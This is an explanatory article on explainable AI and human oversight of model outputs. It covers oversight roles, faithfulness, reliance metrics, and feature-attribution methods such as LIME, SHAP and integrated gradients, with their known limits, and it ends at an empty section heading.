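# Explainable AI and Interface Transparency for Human Oversight of Model Outputs

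## What human oversight needs from an explanation

The field of explainable AI develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Human oversight means assigning someone to watch such a system and step in when it goes wrong. Laws increasingly require oversight of systems whose mistakes can harm people, and designers try to support it by displaying information about what an output is based on next to the output.

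*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a general framework for oversight with an ordinary case from radiology. A hospital runs an AI tool over CT scans of the head to find acute haemorrhages. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient is bleeding. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's result, then accepts or corrects the result.

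In this example, the tool's result is the output, and the radiologist is the overseer, meaning a person responsible for detecting faulty AI outputs and able to reject, correct or stop them. The highlights and the probability are forms of interface-level transparency, which is information about an output's basis that appears where people read the output. Highlights often come from feature attribution, a method that scores how much each input (a pixel, a word, a field on a loan form) contributed to the model's output. If the hospital also had a language model draft the report, the screen could show citations to clinical guidelines and a reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes before its final answer. The value of all this information for oversight depends on whether it helps the radiologist notice the scans that the tool got wrong.

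### Different people, different explanations

Several people besides the radiologist can use an explanation. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone reviews individual outputs before they can do harm. In the systemic layer, developers look at the system's behaviour across many cases, for instance to see whether accuracy is drifting, and retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, an officer or auditor checks whether the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual obligations.

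A developer needs to know what the model is really using in order to fix it. An auditor needs records that cover many decisions and can usually wait for them. For people affected by a decision, such as a patient or a rejected loan applicant, the explanation should let them understand, review and challenge it, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A list of reasons that does this well may do little to help a loan officer who must decide immediately whether a particular recommendation is mistaken.

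Overseers ask for more than explanations. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they used what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or focused on borderline cases. Afterwards, they asked to understand what the system could do and how it made decisions. They also wanted a clear account of their own role, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI.

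One person can hold more than one of these positions. The radiologist who uses the tool to diagnose also oversees it, and the two jobs can conflict, for example when a hospital wants scans read quickly.

### Four conditions, and the part an explanation can play

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person must meet four conditions to reduce risk effectively, and that meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

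Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, the admissions officer's ability to disregard the assessment may be enough. A stop button that does not work provides no causal power, even if its user believes it works. Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all the intention to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due. A racist in charge of an admissions system could have the first three and use them to override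 high rankings of applicants of colour.

The EDPS describes two cases in which oversight failed for reasons that no explanation would have fixed. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school-exam grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group lacked the causal power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the system. But management set targets for volume, which made staff less intent on protecting claimants, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

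Sterz and colleagues map sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight onto their four conditions. "System understandability", their heading for explainable AI, contributes only to epistemic access. Ten other factors also improve epistemic access, including training, domain expertise and motivation. Three reduce it: exhaustion, time pressure, and automation bias, the habit of letting an automated result replace one's own search for information.

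In the CT scan example, a heat map can direct the radiologist to the region that influenced the tool, but the radiologist still has to know what blood looks like on a scan, which kinds of patient the tool handles badly, and the consequences of a delay for a second scan. The EDPS also says that explanations typically clarify a system's routine decisions but may not expose its limits in exceptional cases, where human judgement matters most.

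The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. Decision support can improve a person's knowledge, but that knowledge is of limited use if they cannot act on it.

According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors requires detectable errors, capable overseers and effective interventions. If the CT tool misses a small bleed, it highlights nothing, so the interface gives no sign of the error and a doctor can find it only by examining the scan independently. A less experienced doctor might do so and still not recognise the bleed. Even if a senior colleague recognises it later, the patient may already have gone home, and correcting the report would no longer prevent the harm.

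Monitoring can be divided into three steps. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An explanation mainly helps with the first step, by making more information available. The overseer can still miss that information on a crowded screen, or misinterpret it because of a strong prior belief in the tool.

### Faithful, plausible and checkable

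A heat map implies that the highlighted pixels mattered to the tool's output, which can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to define and test the two separately.

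The CT tool might have learned to react to a marker that technicians place on emergency scans. A heat map that highlighted the marker would look absurd, but it would be faithful, and the radiologist would learn of the fault from it. A heat map that highlighted a dense patch of tissue instead would be plausible but would hide the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg regard the plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

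Usefulness is also a separate property, as they show with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers. Yet the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model worked. Therefore, people performing better with explanations in an experiment is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

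People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that scoring highlights by their resemblance to those human annotators chose measures plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

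How much faithfulness an overseer needs depends on whether they can check the output directly. If the software highlights the right spot, the radiologist can quickly check whether there is blood in the scan, however the software reached its answer. An explanation is verifiable to the extent that it lets a person check the output with less effort than doing the task alone. Verifiability is not enough for the developer looking for the marker problem, who needs a faithful explanation. An overseer who cannot check the answer, and can only ask whether the system had good grounds for it, also needs a faithful explanation.

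Citations raise the same issue. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) separates two practices that researchers had both called "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, whether or not the model used them, while contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement.

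Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A NASA fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer, whichever model produced it. Whether a document contributed to the answer depends on what the answer would have been without that document in the training data. Under this test, the document contributed if the answer would have been "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have been "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim in different units. Worledge and colleagues limit their definition to training data, but the same reasoning extends to a document that a search tool supplies with the question. Such a document contributed if removing it would change the claim.

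In post-rationalization, a model cites a source for a statement that it produced without relying on that source. The source may still support the statement, so a reader who checks it might wrongly infer that the model works from its sources and check the next answer less carefully.

### Measuring what overseers do

Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. All three describe behaviour, so they differ from trust: a person can distrust a tool and still follow it for lack of an alternative.

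Researchers have not settled on one way to score reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures. Ten looked only at the final decision and counted reliance as appropriate if that decision was correct. By that measure, a radiologist who had already spotted a bleed when the tool flagged it would be scored as relying appropriately, without having assessed the tool. Another ten used a stricter method that compares the person's decision before and after the advice. They considered only cases where either the person or the AI was right at the start, but not both. This method shows more about whether people can tell good advice from bad, but it requires them to do the task themselves first, which many real overseers never do.

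In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report both how often people agree with correct predictions and the error recovery rate. This rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person rejects and replaces with the right answer, so it excludes cases where a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis but substitutes another wrong one. A false alarm occurs when a person flags a correct output or line of reasoning as wrong.

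These measures have to be read together, because anyone can catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but will then also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory separates a change in suspicion from a change in the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for oversight. The framework's two central quantities are sensitivity, or how well people can detect errors, and response bias, their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

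The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, the measure of response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the overseer rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. A higher c means the overseer demands more evidence of a fault before rejecting an output, and so accepts more of them.

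Take an invented reviewer who sees 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 30 | 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | 45 | 18 |
| Mistaken decisions | 70 + 45 = 115 | 80 + 18 = 98 |
| Overall accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12 | −0.84 + 2.05 = 1.21 |
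| Criterion, c | 1.08 | 1.45 |

Overall accuracy rises, but ten more errors get through. Sensitivity improves slightly. If only sensitivity had changed, the reviewer would have caught about 32 errors and raised about 41 false alarms. If only the criterion had changed, the reviewer would have caught about 19 errors and raised about 20 false alarms, which is close to what happened, so the explanations mainly made the reviewer more willing to accept the model's outputs.

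Accuracy hides this because most outputs are correct. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would make 100 mistakes and be more accurate than the reviewer who worked without explanations. Accuracy can also hide changes in how real people make judgments. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between interface designs in a word-puzzle task, but the designs with an AI recommendation led people to require less evidence before judging that a theme was present.

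Whether greater acceptance is bad depends on the stakes. In the invented case, the explanations prevent 27 false alarms but let through ten additional errors, so they do more harm than good if a missed error is more than 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as signal detection and gives a general rule for the best threshold. With nine correct outputs for every wrong one and equal stakes, a reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If the stakes are ten times higher for wrong outputs, this ratio falls to 0.9. The danger of missing a haemorrhage would presumably justify a low threshold, but a radiologist who reads the tool's highlights as reassurance would be raising it.

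## Scoring the inputs behind a prediction

Feature attribution scores for an image usually appear as a heat map, also known as a saliency map. For a loan application, they may appear as coloured bars that separate the fields that raised the credit score from those that lowered it. Two methods can give the same input very different scores because each compares the real input with a different alternative.

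### Removing parts of the input

The simplest method, occlusion, covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. In words and symbols, following Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*:

score of part j = f(x) − f(x without j)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the full input x. To explain a CT result, software could grey out one square of the scan at a time and map how much the predicted probability of a bleed falls. The software only has to run the model, so this method works on a commercial product whose internals the hospital cannot see. Researchers apply the same idea to the documents given to language models.

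Occlusion gives misleading scores when parts of the input are redundant. If a scan shows two bleeds and either is enough to trigger the alarm, covering one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero. The software also has to fill the covered area with something, such as a grey square. Real scans don't contain grey squares, so the square itself may affect the output.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many parts at once in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described the procedure:

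1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of variants, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. The fitted weights are the explanation.

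In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variants z. The bracket is the gap between the real model's output and the simple model's, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Like occlusion, LIME needs only the model's outputs. With 5,000 variants, LIME explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, and one from an image network of the time in about ten minutes.

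A person has to choose σ, the parts and the form of the simple model, and a poor choice of any of them can make the explanation worse. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no weighted sum will be faithful to it. The variants are also random, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

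### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

Suppose a lender's model looks at income and debt, and gives an applicant, Ana, a credit score of 70. With neither feature known, the score would be 20. It would be 40 with her income only and 30 with her debt only. The rise to explain is therefore 50 points. How much of it income brings depends on which feature comes first:

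| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 40 − 20 = 20 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Debt, then income | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 20 |

Shapley values give income 30 and debt 20, which add up to the 50. Occlusion would have given income 70 − 30 = 40 and debt 70 − 40 = 30. Those add up to 70 because the model gives 20 extra points for having a good income and low debt together, and occlusion counts these points twice. Shapley values split them equally between income and debt.

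With more features, the formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is how much the output changes when i is added to S. For Ana there are two orderings, so each weight is one half.

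Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output (local accuracy), absent features must score zero (missingness), and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features (consistency). This result is a large part of SHAP's appeal, though it depends on a prior choice of how to define v(S).

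Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running LIME's procedure with different weights, which are largest for variants that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. It requires only the model's outputs. Faster versions use the model's structure, so they require access to it. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for decision trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks.

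### Compared with whom?

Most models cannot run with a blank field, so "income only" needs an interpretation. One option is to fill the missing field with the value from a reference applicant, known as the baseline. Suppose the numbers above came from a baseline with typical income and typical debt. The lender could equally compare Ana with someone who has her income but typical debt. That person scores 40, so there are only 30 points to explain, and all of them are attributed to debt.

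| Ana compared with | Their score | Income gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income, typical debt | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Ana's income, typical debt | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Typical income, Ana's debt | 30 | 40 | 0 |

The model, the applicant and the output are the same in every row. Each row's score is correct for a different comparison, so a loan officer who sees "income: 0" without the name of the comparison may conclude that the model ignores income.

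Software often averages over many reference people, but it still has to treat the features in one of two ways, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The marginal version draws the unknown features from the reference group without regard to the known ones. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and run the model on them. The conditional version draws only values that fit with what is known. Suppose a model takes income as an input but not postcode, and people in some postcodes earn more. Knowing the postcode then changes the expected income and the expected score, so postcode gets credit although the model does not use it. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other.

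The choice between marginal and conditional values often depends on how long they take to estimate. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses marginal values to explain predictions about explosive compounds because conditional values take longer to estimate, but it acknowledges that marginal values ignore the dependence between features.

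### Following the gradient

Another way to score the inputs to a neural network is to use gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A plain gradient map shows this rate for every pixel.

Gradients miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Imagine a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map gives x no credit, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real one, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance:

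IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the baseline is 0, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. It also needs gradients, which are not available from a product that returns only answers. Ordinary decision trees have no useful gradients.

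The choice of baseline also affects these scores. For images, the baseline is often entirely black, so a black pixel is identical to it and scores zero however much the model relies on that pixel. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the medical example of a heart rate of 0, which means the heart has stopped. With a baseline of 0, that reading would score zero even if it caused the model to raise an alarm.

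Sundararajan and colleagues also compared their method, integrated gradients, with Shapley values on a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, which limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They argued, however, that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions. Others found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supplied four corrected sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

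### Asking what would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. To find one, software searches for an input that produces the desired output and is as close as possible to the real input. The search needs only the model's outputs, although gradients make it faster.

Suppose the lender approves scores of 60 or more. Ben has the same income as Ana but typical debt, so he scores 40 and the lender rejects him. His counterfactual explanation is that he would have scored 70 with debts as low as Ana's. Compared with the typical applicant, his Shapley values are 20 for income and 0 for debt, because his debt is typical. Yet debt is the feature he should change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call the search for such changes algorithmic recourse, one of the tasks on which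 they tested attribution methods.

Anyone able to run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed input. An overseer could use one to expose a fault, such as the CT tool's probability of a bleed falling sharply when the technicians' marker is removed from the scan. However, a prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and the software has to choose which to show. The closest may be useless to a loan applicant if it requires being ten years younger. A counterfactual may also describe the model accurately but be bad advice. For example, a model could score applicants higher for opening a second bank account, even though that would not make them better at repaying loans.

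### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model, and the user does not know where. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) restates the conclusion for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications), saying that LIME and SHAP explanations may be unfaithful to the model, so models that are interpretable by design are often preferable.

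A leading example is the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a sum of separate contributions:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function can be drawn as a curve, so a loan officer could look up how many points an income of 30,000 adds. The explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot be unfaithful. A pure sum cannot include the 20 extra points Ana gets for combining good income with low debt, but the designer can add a term for a pair of features.

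Interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tabular data, though lost accuracy is the usual objection to them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine alternatives, including large pre-trained networks. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.843, against 0.844 for the best alternative, and processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that alternative took over 19 minutes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and explainable boosting machines were among the two best at predicting quantities.

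Simpler models can do much worse than black boxes. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), a logistic regression scored 0.22 out of 1 and a decision tree 0.45, while a black-box model of boosted trees scored 0.64. The paper's interpretable neural network scored 0.63. Rudin's advice therefore works well for a lender with twenty named columns of data. It helps the radiologist less, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a curve for each pixel would explain nothing.

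### Do the scores depend on the model?

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this principle into two tests for image networks.

In the first test, the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others as trained. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network had learned nothing about how the images related to their true labels. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

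Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps were crisp and attractive, but they hardly changed when the researchers destroyed the network's weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, also failed. The failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

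Randomizing just the top layers made the pattern of positive and negative scores from integrated gradients unrelated to the original, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the outline of the image appears regardless of what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

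*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results of the original test depend on the task. If every image contains one object on a plain background, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps of that object, for different reasons. The paper's experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other tasks. Passing the test also proves little, because a map that changes with the model can still misrepresent it.

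### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial where one method scored a bankruptcy as contributing to the denial, while another scored it as weighing against the denial.

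The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, but not about differences in the raw numbers, since methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions, and signed rank agreement adds the requirement that their signs match.

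They then applied six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to models for tables, text and images:

- **Criminal risk scores, with seven features.** For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- **News articles.** For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words were in the same position.
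- **Photographs.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same risk score and chose which to rely on. When they saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP about two-thirds of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them.

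Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, while SHAP describes the effect of the input's difference from a baseline, so both can be right. Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts to such choices and propose that anyone who reports attributions also report the baseline and other assumptions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) found signs of the same thing in language models, where training a model to give explanations that matched LIME's scores did little to improve their match with integrated gradients, and vice versa. But an overseer who sees only one heat map can't tell which kind of change it describes.

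Retraining a model can change the explanation too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can get different SHAP scores even when they make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and spending move together, so a model can use either. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next a model that relies on spending. A faithful ranking must then change between the two models, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. Leaving the two features tied avoids this problem, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

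People can also manipulate attributions to conceal a feature that a model uses, as earlier work cited by Krishna and colleagues showed.

### What a score cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit. They consider someone who wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the score, or whether a diagnosis would change if the watermark on the X-ray did. The person sees only the attributions and must choose between two possible answers.

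The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Completeness has the same meaning as for integrated gradients: the scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would have got from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

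- The feature can vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the person is asking about.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing:

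specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The proof is easiest to follow with a single feature, where completeness requires the score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. A model that is rising at x and one that is falling at x can have the same output there and the same baseline average, so they get the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near x, some model has both, because its outputs far from x can be adjusted to give the required average. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply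 that the feature is irrelevant. Ben's zero for debt is a small example. The paper also cites a clinical-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

A method that lacks a guarantee for every possible model might still work on real ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they showed that for a family of very simple curves and suitable baselines, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Then they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested how well the scores showed whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad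 and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

The theorem still leaves ways to learn how a model behaves. For a linear model, the scores reveal its behaviour. Plain gradients, which are not complete, reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Knowing how the model was trained might also help. A person can also query the model directly. For a spurious signal involving ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases with no false positives, provided that the model's output does not change too abruptly. The theorem shows that the way SHAP divides up the difference from the baseline is a poor guide to what would happen if the input changed, not that the division is incorrect.

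*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent which features matter. Its example is a smooth two-feature model in which one feature alone determines the prediction. Defenders of SHAP can reply that a Shapley value is designed to also reflect the model's outputs for other inputs. This defends the mathematics, but it also means that the scores do not measure what most people looking at a bar chart would assume.

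### The case for using attributions anyway

One defence of attributions is that researchers can test them directly. In a deletion test, software removes the highest-scoring inputs first and records how quickly the output falls. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall faster than it does when inputs are removed at random. No person judges whether the scores look right, so looking plausible does not improve the result.

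Deletion tests have the same weakness as occlusion. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the output may fall simply because the network was never trained on images with holes in them. One remedy is to remove the top-scoring inputs from all the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy drops. By that test, many popular methods were no better than random scores, according to a summary in *Position* (2026). But the new model may have learned to use other inputs, so the test does not directly measure how faithful the scores are to the original model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted inputs.

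Other tests can penalize methods unfairly. A common one makes a small change to the input and lowers a method's rating if its scores change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that this largely ignores changes in the model's output. If the output changed too, the scores may have been right to change, and the problem is in the network rather than the method. Similarly, *Position* cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which seven saliency methods performed significantly worse than radiologists. This is a serious warning to anyone who uses such maps to locate disease, but it does not show that the maps were unfaithful, because the network may have relied on the wrong part of the image.

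Another safeguard is to ask a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method for it, which may be as simple as changing one feature and running the model again. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple models with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. For the CT tool, this would mean scoring the whole marker or the whole suspect region instead of single pixels. *XALIGN* (2026) shows analysts where TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME disagree, so that they know where to look more closely before they act. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because methods that rely on the same assumption can make the same mistake.

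The best evidence that attributions are useful comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69%, although it scored lower on the original test.

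In a second experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's highlights, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group that took a second look without the highlights, and snow is unusually easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. Still, LIME suits this task because a developer needs only a lead, can look at many predictions before forming a suspicion, and can confirm it by removing the feature and retraining. A radiologist with one scan and a few minutes can't compare many predictions or retrain the model.

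### Whether newer methods do better

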